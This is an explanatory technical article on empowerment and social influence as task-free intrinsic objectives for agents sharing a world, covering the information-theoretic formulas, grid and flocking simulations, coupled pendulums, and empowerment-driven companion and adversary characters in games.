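# Empowerment and social influence as objectives for agents that act among other agents

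## What empowerment measures, and why other agents change it

Empowerment measures how far an agent can affect what it will later perceive. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005, with animals and simulated organisms in mind. Others have since used it as an intrinsic reward, which comes from an agent's relation to its surroundings rather than from success at a set task. An agent with such a reward moves towards situations in which it could do many different things, or helps others reach them. Social influence is a related measure of how much one agent's action changes what other agents do. Both are measured in bits. Both are harder to define and interpret when several agents share a world, because the result of an action then depends on how the others respond.

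An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a person, a robot or a video game character. The state, s, describes the world at one moment in enough detail that the probabilities of what happens next don't depend on anything earlier. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. With a single agent, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. If two agents act at once, the next state depends on both actions, so the probability becomes P(s′|s,a,b), where b is the second agent's action. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses this setup, with a human and a robot who both act at every step and a state that covers them both.

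### A utility function without a task

Designers usually control an artificial system's behavior by writing a utility function, which scores how good each situation is, and they write a new one for each task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one function that would work everywhere. They noticed that many task-specific scores resemble each other. Their companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment*, lists the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and the money in a person's bank account. More of any of these gives the creature more things it could do next. The researchers' slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Othello players had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

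In *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the intuition with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how owning one would change their lives, because they value being prepared.

Empowerment measures how many results an agent can reliably tell apart and bring about. Counting the available actions would be a crude way to measure this, because a hundred buttons that all ring the same bell give no more control than one button, and an action with a random result gives less control than one with a certain result. The calculation needs only the relation between actions and later sensor readings. It has no term for a goal, so it needs no task and applies unchanged when a robot gains an extra sensor or loses a leg.

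Salge and colleagues acknowledge that, because empowerment is so general, an agent that maximises it will not go to the state its designer wants it to reach if that state offers few options. Unlike curiosity, empowerment does not reward learning, so it gives an agent with plenty of control where it stands no reason to explore further, even if the agent knows little about its world.

### Mutual information, channel capacity and the formula

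Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from learning something else. Between an agent's action A and its later sensor reading S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A),

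where H(S′|A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action. The quantity is large when the readings vary a lot and the action accounts for the variation. It also depends on how often the agent takes each action, since an agent that always does the same thing produces no variation for its actions to explain.

Klyubin and colleagues removed that dependence with a tool from the theory of communication. Claude Shannon had described a channel as the set of probabilities p(y|x) that a receiver gets signal y when a sender transmits x. The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can reach. Klyubin and colleagues treated the agent's actions as the transmitted signal and its own later sensor reading as the received one. For a sequence of n actions starting in state s, the n-step empowerment is

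E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s),

with S′ the reading after the last action. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, without looking at its sensors on the way. For noisy worlds the standard method of finding the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities, shifts weight towards the actions whose results differ most from the average result, and repeats this until the value settles.

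Sequences matter because some effects depend on several actions together. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a small example. An agent picks 0 or 1 twice, and the world then displays 0 if the two picks agree and 1 if they differ. If each pick is a coin flip, neither pick alone gives any information about the display, but the two together determine it, so the two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

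When nothing is random, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. On an infinite square grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay put reaches 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits for five. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box to the grid. An immovable box blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can choose where the box ends up as well as where it stands itself. That gain disappears if the agent has no sensor for the box, because empowerment deliberately counts only effects the agent can perceive. As Klyubin and colleagues remark in the companion paper, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but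 if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control.

Empowerment describes what an agent could do. Measuring it involves finding the action probabilities that maximize the information the channel carries, but an agent that seeks empowerment does not choose its actions according to those probabilities. It may walk to the middle of a room, where it can reach many places, and then stand still.

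### Effective empowerment

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show how much maximising over action distributions matters. An agent has 100 actions. In its present state, 99 of them lead to state 1 and the hundredth leads to state 2. If the agent picks uniformly at random, it nearly always lands in state 1, so the mutual information between action and result is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Capacity is reached by putting half the probability on the hundredth action and sharing the other half among the remaining 99. The two results are then equally likely, and the value is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, the full value of a choice between two places.

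The gap between uniform choice and capacity can widen as an agent looks further ahead. Jung and colleagues also work through a world of three states, one of which is a trap the agent can't leave. From a state next to the trap, the agent has two actions with clearly different results. Over five steps it has 32 action sequences, many of which end in the trap. The effective number of distinguishable outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five under uniform choice, but stays at 2 at capacity.

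*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the term effective empowerment for the mutual information under the policies that agents actually follow, which are neither uniform nor capacity-achieving. It does not maximise over the human's actions, because an observer has samples of what a person does but none of what a person who behaved differently would do. The paper's full objective sums this quantity over time, with less weight on later steps. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adopts effective empowerment for a similar practical reason, as a version of empowerment that is tractable to compute. Belikov calls a similar one-step quantity on-policy empowerment and notes that it can never exceed empowerment proper, which is the maximum over all policies, including the one in use.

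Effective empowerment measures something different from empowerment, rather than roughly estimating it. If an office worker has never used a fire exit, the exit counts fully towards their empowerment but not at all towards their effective empowerment, so locking it would lower only the former. Effective empowerment can also rise when a person's habits become more varied but their options stay the same. Which measure is preferable depends on whether unused options deserve protection, which can't be settled by information theory.

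### How another agent's policy enters the channel

Suppose now that a second agent acts at the same moment as the first. The first agent's channel has to say what follows from action a, and that depends on b, which the first agent does not choose. The way to get rid of b is to average over it, with the second agent's policy as the weights:

p(s′|s,a) = Σ over b of π(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b).

The second agent's policy is part of the environment the first agent faces, so a change in that policy can raise or lower the first agent's empowerment even if P stays the same. If the second agent sees the first agent's move before acting, π(b|s,a) replaces π(b|s), and the channel also includes the second agent's reactions.

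A person with a two-way switch makes this concrete. The switch has no wire to the lamp. A second agent looks at the switch and then turns the lamp on or off, and the person sees the lamp. Since the lamp simply shows what the second agent did, the chance of each lamp setting given each switch position is the second agent's policy, with nothing added. If that agent passes the choice on wrongly with probability ε, equally often in both directions, the person's empowerment over the lamp is

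1 − h(ε), where h(ε) = − ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε).

The table gives the result for four ways of relaying. Its last column shows the effective empowerment of a person who sets the switch to "on" nine times out of ten.

| What the second agent does | Error rate ε | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment at 90% "on" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays faithfully | 0 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Makes random errors 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.211 |
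| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reverses the choice | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |

An error rate of 10% reduces the person's empowerment by almost half, because the person cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail. Constant reversal does not reduce it at all. The lamp still depends entirely on the switch, and a person who knows about the reversal can set the switch the other way. A person who does not know gets the wrong lamp setting every time but still has 1 bit of empowerment, because the formula uses the true channel and does not account for what the person believes or wants.

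An agent that computes its own empowerment can only use the channel as it understands it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that such an agent needs a causal model of how its actions affect its later sensor readings, and that a poor model distorts the value. For example, the agent may avoid a region that seems noisy only because it has not explored it enough. When other agents are present, the model must include a response model, which is whatever the agent or its designer uses to predict how another agent would act if circumstances were different. The relay calculation also assumes that the second agent keeps the same policy while the maximisation tries every possible pattern of switch use. If the second agent grew careless when the person switched too often, the calculation would be wrong, even if the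 second agent's error rate under the person's present habits were known exactly.

The 2005 papers dealt with single agents, but *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* does briefly consider a predator. The suggestion there is to assume that every action has the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent, which makes empowerment zero in that event and lowers it wherever that event is likely. *Perception-action loops of multiple agents* later extended the underlying model of sensing and acting from one agent to several. In a more recent treatment, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, regard each agent's own actions as the signal and everyone else's as noise on the line. In one dimension, with effects that simply add up and bell-shaped noise, their capacity becomes

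½ log₂ (1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference)).

With a signal of variance 3 and sensor noise of variance 1, an agent acting alone has 1 bit of empowerment. A neighbour whose actions add interference of variance 2 cuts that to half a bit.

Empowerment falls in this example because the neighbour is unpredictable. A neighbour who pushed just as hard, but always in the same direction, would shift the agent's readings without adding noise to them. Predictable agents can also reduce empowerment. Someone who always holds a door shut, for example, leaves the other person with no control over it. Other agents can increase empowerment as well. In a case that Belikov describes, two agents take turns sending each other messages. If B always answers a given message in the same way, and different messages in different ways, then A controls what it hears next, and A's empowerment equals the logarithm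 of the number of messages it can send. Both agents could collect a high reward for exchanging arbitrary symbols, even if the symbols mean nothing.

### Correlation is not influence

The formulas so far require the channel p(s′|s,a) to describe what happens because the agent takes action a, which may be very different from what usually accompanies that action in recorded data.

Belikov's example is a robot that watches a dealer. At each step the dealer adds a random card to a stack on the table, and the robot waves left if the card is red and right if it is black. After ten cards, anyone can work out all ten of the robot's movements from the stack without error, so the mutual information between the movements and the final state of the table is 10 bits. But the robot had no effect on the stack, because the cards determined both its movements and the final stack.

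Replacing mutual information with capacity does not help here. In a channel estimated from a log of such sessions, each sequence of movements goes with exactly one red-and-black pattern in the stack, so maximising over the input probabilities still gives 10 bits. The channel itself is wrong. It should be estimated by intervention instead, which means setting a variable from outside, cutting it off from whatever normally determines it, and observing what follows. If the experimenter makes the robot wave according to private coin flips, the robot's movements make no difference to the stack, so the true capacity from movements to stack is zero.

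Salge and colleagues define empowerment using the probabilities that result from intervening on the action. Observed data are enough only when one can rule out a common cause of the action and the outcome, and any effect of the outcome on the action. The 2005 papers make the same point by removing the arrow from sensor to action in their diagram of the agent, so that it chooses independently of the state, which they call "free will". *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how children and adults learn about causes, gives three conditions for an ideal intervention: it must not result from the variables under study, it must act directly on its target, and it must not affect later variables by another route. The copying robot fails the first condition. Yiu and colleagues argue that deliberate actions often meet all three, which is why people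 can learn about causes by trying things.

A reward function can partly guard against copying. Belikov compares two ways to score action sequences. One score grows with how unpredictable the whole sequence was at the start, and copying the dealer earns the full amount. The other counts only how unpredictable each action was when the robot took it, with the card already in view. Copying then earns nothing, because the card determines the movement. This stricter score is no longer a mutual information, and it can be negative. If the dealer takes each card away after showing it, a copied movement leaves no trace from which to reconstruct it, which lowers the score by one bit. A notebook gives the robot real influence, because its writing causes the marks that stay on the page. The stricter score is then highest for a robot that fills the page with random symbols, which is real control but has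 no evident use.

Seeing the cards perfectly gives the robot no power over them either. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof of the general case. An agent that fully observes a hidden n-bit quantity has zero empowerment if none of its actions has any effect. An agent that never observes that quantity can still have m bits of empowerment over an unrelated variable that it can set freely.

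When several agents share an environment, their actions are often correlated because of a common cause. Two drivers may brake together because the same light turned red, so their braking is strongly correlated even if neither noticed the other. Whether one driver influenced the other depends on what the other would have done if the first had kept going. A counterfactual action is one that the agent did not take, considered in the same situation to see what would have followed. The influence reward uses counterfactual actions to reward an agent for how far its action shifts the probabilities of another agent's action.

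Answering a counterfactual question requires more information than predicting the effect of an intervention. In the relay with 10% errors, an experimenter who sets the switch to "on" many times will find the lamp on in nine cases out of ten, and the empowerment formula needs only frequencies of this kind. But when the person chooses "on" and the lamp stays off, whether choosing "off" would have turned it on depends on why the relay failed. It would have if the second agent had misread the instructions that day and swapped the two positions, but not if the agent had dozed off and left the lamp dark regardless of the switch. Experiments that record only the switch and the lamp may not distinguish these explanations, because a second agent that swaps the positions on a tenth of all days produces the same error rate as one that ignores the switch on a fifth of them and leaves the lamp on or off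 at random.

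## Groups in which each agent maximises its own empowerment

Computing an agent's empowerment among other agents requires specifying the others' policies. This is complicated when the others also maximise their own empowerment, because what agent A can control depends on what agent B does, and B chooses by a similar calculation about A. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) made the first calculations of this kind in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, using agents that move around a grid and obstruct each other.

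### Collisions and crowds

In their first experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents on an 8-by-8 grid with edges that wrap around. Each agent moves one tile per step, and a move fails if it would make the two bodies overlap. Each agent senses its own position and between zero and all six bits of the other's position. Empowerment rose with the number of shared bits, but only when the agents could collide. Collisions without information about the other agent gave no gain. They concluded that a drive for empowerment could lead agents to interact and to share information.

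That conclusion depends heavily on the version of empowerment they measured. In their "blind" version, the agent uses the same action probabilities wherever it starts, and the calculation ignores where it started. An unobstructed agent that is equally likely to start on any tile is also equally likely to end on any tile, whichever way it moves, so its blind empowerment is zero. Collisions raise this slightly, because an agent that tried to move right is slightly more likely to find the other agent on its right, but all the values were below about 0.016 bits. If the calculation takes the starting tile into account and the sensors are accurate, an agent that can move in four directions on an empty grid already has 2 bits of empowerment. That is the maximum for four actions, so a second agent can only reduce it.

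In the second experiment, a crowd moved at random, and each agent sensed only how many others were near it. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. This result too is partly due to the choice of sensor, because an agent alone on the grid could not perceive its own movement. When the grid was packed, empowerment was low because agents could not move.

Agents acted on their empowerment only in the third experiment, where a thousand of them shared a 100-by-100 grid. After every million moves, the program used all the statistics gathered so far to calculate the empowerment associated with each sensor reading, and agents then moved towards the readings with the highest empowerment. Their response model was therefore the group's average past behaviour, including an opening period of random movement. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of other agents. None of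 these structures lasted, because each one changed the statistics, and therefore the rule for moving, until the new rule dissolved the structure.

### What coordination adds

*Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, by the same three researchers, takes a more theoretical approach. It models two agents acting at once as senders whose signals reach a single receiver, the next state of the world. It compares how much information the pair can put into the world when the agents choose independently and when a signal visible to both coordinates their choices.

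Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 and the world displays the sum. If they choose independently, they can convey at most 1.5 bits between them. If they coordinate so that both pick 0 a third of the time and both pick 1 a third of the time, the three possible sums are equally likely, and the total rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. A search through about 1.5 million small channels found none in which coordination more than doubled the total.

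Part of this gain is information that was already in the shared signal. Once that is subtracted, coordination never raises the total, though it can change how much control each agent has. For example, suppose the world displays 0 if A and B make the same pick and 1 if they differ. If B picks by flipping a coin that A can't see, A has no control over the display, but if A learns B's pick in advance from the shared signal, A controls the whole bit. In other channels the agents can use the signal to take turns.

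Small details can determine whether two agents interfere with each other. The table shows the maximum information, in bits, that two agents on a line can jointly encode in their positions in one step. The agents cannot occupy the same tile, and if both try to move to the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random.

| Starting distance | Left and right only | With the option to stay, independent | With the option to stay, coordinated |
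|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile apart | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles apart | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Two adjacent agents that can only move left or right can bump into each other, but their four combinations of moves still lead to four different arrangements, so neither agent loses any control. If they can also stay put, some combinations lead to the same arrangement, and coordination then helps.

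Capdepuy and colleagues expected agents driven by empowerment to start coordinating spontaneously. These results support that only weakly, because they cover a single step and measure what the pair achieves rather than what each agent gains. Coordination also adds less than a tenth of a bit on the line.

### One agent's signal is another agent's noise

Shah and colleagues treat each agent's own future state as its receiver and the other agents' actions as noise. Communication engineers call this arrangement an interference channel, and it resembles telephone lines with crosstalk. The method extends *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023), which made empowerment computable for a single agent by assuming that its actions are weak.

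If actions are weak, their effects are close to proportional to their size and simply add up. The calculation starts by running the whole system forward for a set time with nobody acting. It then asks how far each agent's final state would shift if one agent's action at one moment changed very slightly. Collecting the answers gives blocks of sensitivities

F(n,m) = ∂x(n) / ∂u(m),

where u(m) is agent m's whole sequence of actions and x(n) is agent n's state at the end. The block F(n,n) describes agent n's control over itself, and F(n,m) describes how much agent m disturbs it. A matrix C(n) picks out the part of the state that agent n senses.

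Each agent is then assumed to vary its actions at random around zero, following a bell curve. Its covariance matrix S(n) records how much each action varies and which actions vary together, and a power budget P(n) limits the total variance. The noise that agent n faces is

N(n) = Z(n) + Σ over m ≠ n of C(n) F(n,m) S(m) F(n,m)ᵀ C(n)ᵀ.

Here Z(n) is the noise in agent n's own sensor, and ᵀ means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. Each term in the sum converts the variation in another agent's actions into variation in what agent n senses. Agent n's empowerment is

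E(n) = ½ ln ( |C(n) F(n,n) S(n) F(n,n)ᵀ C(n)ᵀ + N(n)| / |N(n)| ).

The bars denote determinants, which measure the volume the readings spread over. The formula therefore compares the spread of readings when agent n acts to the spread from noise alone.

The agent still has to choose S(n), which means dividing its budget among different patterns of action, such as pushing steadily or pushing first and pulling later. The best division comes from a procedure called water-filling. Picture a container with an uneven floor, in which each section stands for one pattern. The floor is low where the agent's control is strong and the noise is weak. Pour the budget in like water. It settles at a common level w, and the depth of water over each section is the power that goes to that pattern:

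pᵢ = max(0, w − floorᵢ), with w set so that the pᵢ add up to P.

Patterns whose floor is above the water level get no power. This division is optimal because a little extra power in pattern i adds empowerment at the rate 1/(2(floorᵢ + pᵢ)). The rate is the same for every pattern under water, so shifting power between them gains nothing. For example, with floors of 1 and 2 and a budget of 3, the water settles at 3, and the two patterns get 2 and 1 units of power.

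With several agents, each agent's power raises the others' floors. Suppose a second agent has the same floors and budget as the first, and half of each agent's power in a pattern reaches the other as noise in that pattern. Because the first agent has chosen 2 and 1, the second faces floors of 2 and 2.5 and chooses 1.75 and 1.25. The first agent then recalculates and chooses 1.875 and 1.125. If they keep taking turns, a procedure called iterative water-filling, both settle at about 1.83 and 1.17. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

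Stronger interference can make the outcome depend on the order and timing of the agents' updates. Suppose each agent's power reaches the other doubled instead of halved. If the agents take turns, whoever starts ends up putting its whole budget into the quieter pattern and gets 1 bit of empowerment, while the other agent uses the noisier pattern and gets 0.66 bits. If they recalculate simultaneously, both switch back and forth between the two patterns forever. Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*, gives conditions under which the procedure reaches a single equilibrium from any starting point. These conditions require the interference between agents to be weak enough.

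Shah and colleagues rely on Wang's conditions, but these hardly matter in their experiments because each agent senses only one angle. The container therefore has only one section, which receives the whole budget whatever the other agents do, so one round of calculation is enough. Multiple equilibria could become a problem for agents that sense several things.

### Choosing an action

Each agent computes empowerment, then picks the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest. Shah and colleagues call this policy egoistic. Under their altruistic policy, an agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for another specified agent. Assistants built to empower a person are based on the same idea. In practice, the agents follow the slope of the empowerment function at each step.

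The method models the other agents' responses in two inconsistent ways. When an agent computes its empowerment, it treats the others as random noise with the strengths found at equilibrium. When it chooses its next action, it assumes that the others do nothing. In fact, the others steer towards higher empowerment, either their own or someone else's. The assumption that they do nothing is probably fairly harmless in the pendulum experiment, where a step lasts a hundredth of a second and the agents recalculate after each one. But the noise assumption covers the whole planning horizon of 1.3 seconds, and it can understate how much control an agent has, because predictable steering adds no noise.

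The mismatch is worse for an altruistic agent, because the noise calculation still has it vary its actions as though it were maximising its own empowerment. The equilibrium is also between imagined random actions that no agent carries out, so it does not guarantee that the agents' actual behaviour is a best response to anything.

### Two linked pendulums

Tiomkin and colleagues had already shown that a single agent maximising its empowerment balances a pendulum upright, with no reward for doing so. The pendulum starts hanging down, and the agent swings it back and forth to build up energy, then balances it after about 13 seconds. Empowerment is high at the top because the pendulum is unstable there, so a tiny push either way makes a large difference to where it is half a second later.

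Shah and colleagues joined the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply torque only to its own hinge and sense only its own angle. The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums ended up upright, generously defined as within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical.

When one agent was much stronger, it usually reached the top and stayed there, and its pull on the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were close, both could reach the top, but each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had when strengths were unequal. A pendulum did not reach the top if its agent had less than about 0.5 units of torque. Shah and colleagues call the joint success cooperation, but neither agent's objective contains any term for the other. Whether one agent's climb helps or hurts the other depends on the tendon and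 on their relative strength.

When the right-hand agent instead maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum swung upright over a much wider range of torques than under the egoistic policy. Giving the right-hand agent more torque widened the range further.

### Flocks that split

Shah and colleagues used the Vicsek model, a standard physics simulation of flocking, for a larger group of 125 agents. Every agent in the model moves at constant speed and tends to turn towards the heading of its neighbours. Such a flock soon flies in a single direction if left alone. In their version, each agent also had some control over its own turning and a sensor for its own heading.

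In the ordinary flock, average empowerment fell steadily as the agents aligned, because an agent that turns away from an aligned crowd gets pulled back and its steering has little lasting effect. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the agents never aligned. They formed thin threads, then settled into two streams moving in opposite directions. The order parameter, which is 1 when all agents share a heading and 0 when their headings cancel out, stayed near 0. Average empowerment stayed well above that of the ordinary flock.

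In another run, one of 100 agents, the leader, maximised its own empowerment, while the other 99 maximised the leader's. The 99 gave up their own freedom of direction by lining up with one another, while the leader flew the opposite way and its empowerment rose. This may be because an agent flying directly against its neighbours is unstable, like an upright pendulum. A small turn to either side grows as the neighbours' pull drags it round.

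The explanation fits the two streams less well. Shah and colleagues think agents inside the band are probably almost perfectly aligned with their neighbours. If so, any gain from opposed neighbours would occur mainly where the streams meet.

### Agents that keep their views open and do align

Other agents that keep their options open behave in almost the opposite way. Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated discs that move in a plane and see one another. An agent's view is a ring of 40 sensors, each dark if other agents fill more than half of its field and light otherwise. At each step the agent can go straight at one of three speeds or turn slightly left or right. It looks four steps ahead, counts the distinct views it could reach after each of these five moves, and takes the move with the highest count, a rule Charlesworth and Turner call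 future state maximisation. If a path would lead to a collision, the agent ignores everything from that point on.

The rule is closely related to empowerment, which also depends on the number of reachable sensor readings when nothing is random. A group of 50 agents following the rule stays together and flies in nearly the same direction, with an order parameter of about 0.98. This happens because an agent flying alongside others can produce many different views by shifting its position among them, whereas an agent that has left the group sees empty sky whatever it does.

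Empowerment works against the alignment built into the physics of the Vicsek flock, whereas the agents in Charlesworth and Turner's simulation align even though nothing pushes them to. Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters, and an agent that values control over its own heading has less reason to stay with a crowd than one that values a varied view. But the two simulations also differ in their physics and in what agents assume about one another, so comparing them can't show how much of the contrast is due to the sensor.

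Both simulations show how much group behaviour an objective without a task can produce. Charlesworth and Turner's swarm resembles starling flocks in its degree of alignment and in how much sky remains visible through it, but neither simulation shows that birds follow such an objective. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, object that empowerment and similar measures leave out the energy that such behaviour requires.

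An agent needs a response model to predict its future views. Charlesworth and Turner's default model assumes that every other agent flies straight on at normal speed. This is never quite true, because the others are choosing their moves in the same way, but it is nearly true once the swarm has aligned, and the assumption helps to align the swarm. Charlesworth and Turner also tried response models with an adjustable degree of alignment. They ran the simulation, measured how aligned the agents were, put that value into the response model and ran the simulation again. The assumed and actual values converged whether the starting value was too high or too low.

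Turner (2023), in *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion*, tested how accurate the response model has to be. With 250 agents and a closely related rule, he added random turns to the paths that each agent predicted for the others, without disturbing the agents' actual movements. Small errors made the group slightly more aligned. Alignment peaked at about 5 to 7 degrees per step, roughly how much the agents actually wandered, so a little noise seems to have made the predictions more realistic. Alignment broke down only when the predicted turns reached about 45 degrees, whereas random turns in the agents' actual movements destroyed it at about 12 degrees.

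Predicting that others will fly straight is riskier when some agents have a preferred direction. In *Causal Entropy, Control and Leadership Dynamics*, Turley and Turner (2026) gave two camps within a 50-agent group different preferred directions. The agents could not tell which of the others had a preference and still predicted that everyone would fly straight. The group held together when the preferences were weak or the two directions were close. Otherwise it broke up, and the agents with a preference either left on their own or took part of the group with them. Adding a conventional tendency to align with near neighbours helped the group stay together, and worked best at a moderate strength.

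## Game characters that raise or lower a player's empowerment

Under the altruistic policy of Shah and colleagues, an agent acts only for another agent's empowerment, not its own. A decade earlier, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) had combined both kinds of empowerment in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*. They wanted a better way to control non-player characters (NPCs), the video game characters that the computer moves. Designers usually script NPCs by hand, and the scripts tend to break when software generates the levels or when players change the world in unplanned ways. Coupled empowerment maximisation refers only to what the characters can do and sense, so the rule can stay the same when the level changes.

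The researchers first built a companion with three duties: to keep the player alive and able to act, to support the player without getting in the way, and to preserve itself so it can keep helping. The companion's rule has no term for the player's goal. It relies instead on the hypothesis that giving a goal-directed player more empowerment amounts to helping them.

### The rule and its three weights

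On each turn the companion takes the action a that maximises

α_P ⟨E_P⟩ + α_T ⟨E_T⟩ + α_C ⟨E_C⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the states that might follow a. E_P is the player's empowerment, from the player's actions to the player's own sensors, and E_C is the companion's. E_T is transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the companion's actions to what the player later senses:

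E_T(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(companion's actions; player's later reading | s).

Transfer empowerment rewards the companion for staying where its actions can affect the player. If the companion is several rooms away, moving one tile doesn't change the player's empowerment, so maximizing E_P doesn't bring it closer, and maximizing E_C may well lead it elsewhere.

Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error, guided by the order of the duties: 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.3 for transfer empowerment and 0.2 for the companion's own. Each character senses its own position, direction and health, and anything within two tiles, but not the other character's health. The companion therefore made no effort to protect the player when α_P was zero.

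### What the companion has to predict

The game is a small dungeon crawler in which the player moves first, then the companion, then any enemies. Each can step in one of four directions, shoot or do nothing. The companion's calculation has two stages.

In the first stage, the companion goes through each of its possible actions and works out how the enemies would respond. This gives the states in which the player will next move, and the companion calculates the player's empowerment there. It then goes through every move the player might make, which gives the states in which the companion will next move, and calculates its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment there.

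Each of those empowerment values requires a second stage of prediction, in which the companion simulates every sequence of n actions, with the other characters' replies in between, to see which sensor readings result. The companion experiments used n = 2. With six actions each for player and companion, that makes 6⁴ = 1,296 courses of play from every starting state, and n = 3 makes 46,656. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) adapts a search method from game-playing programs to approximate empowerment, because the exact calculation scales badly.

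Both stages need a model of how the other characters respond. The companion knows the enemies' rule, which is to always chase or shoot the nearest character who isn't an enemy. It assumes the player is equally likely to take any available action. Players don't act this way, and the assumption soon caused problems.

### How the companion behaved

Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a few small scenarios to test each duty. In the first, an enemy was about to shoot the player. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion shot the enemy for any positive α_P, even when the enemy posed no threat to the companion. Stepping into the line of fire also scored well.

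The companion protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points. In most games, a wounded character moves as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero. If the player has three health points and the companion looks two steps ahead, a shot doesn't change the player's calculated empowerment. The researchers therefore changed the dynamics so that each action works with probability γ = health / maximum health and otherwise has the same result as doing nothing. For a player on open floor who senses only position and can step in four directions or stay put, one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits at full health, 1 bit at half health and half a bit at a quarter. With this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

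The second duty was to follow the player through a narrow corridor, which reduces the companion's own empowerment. If only position counted, a character could reach 13 tiles in two steps from the middle of a room but only 5 from inside a corridor, a loss of about 1.38 bits. At a weight of 0.2, this lowers the companion's score by 0.28 points, so at a weight of 0.3 it must gain about 0.92 bits of transfer empowerment to make entering the corridor worthwhile. In the actual game, which also counts direction and shooting, the companion followed the player when α_T was at least 0.3 and the other weights had their default values. It also kept out of the player's way without any learning or explicit instruction. Standing directly beside the player blocks a move and lowers E_P, so the companion preferred the diagonal tiles, where it could stay close without blocking the player.

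The response model failed in this part of the tests because it treated the player as being as likely to shoot the companion as to take any other action, so the companion tended to flee from the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by making the companion ignore any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They call this trust, and they regard some such coordination as strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. The correction applies only to the first stage, so the empowerment calculations in the second stage still allow for the player attacking the companion at any moment.

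In the last scenario, enemies threatened both characters at once. The companion dodged its own attacker while the player took a hit, killed the player's attacker before the fatal shot, and then dealt with the remaining enemy. When the player had only one health point left, so that the first hit would have been fatal, the companion sacrificed itself.

### Reversing the sign

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) turned the companion into an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. Their default weights were 0.5 for the NPC's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer empowerment, with a look-ahead of three steps. Transfer empowerment keeps its positive weight because an attacker, like a helper, needs to be able to affect the player.

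A character's behavior depended on the weights given to its own empowerment and the player's. In an arena divided by a wall with narrow gaps, an adversary with a ranged attack and the default weights stayed in its own half and shot the player only if the player came in. When the researchers strengthened the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and reduced the weight on the adversary's own to almost zero, it went through the gap and hunted the player. When they armed the player too, the adversary dodged and kept its distance.

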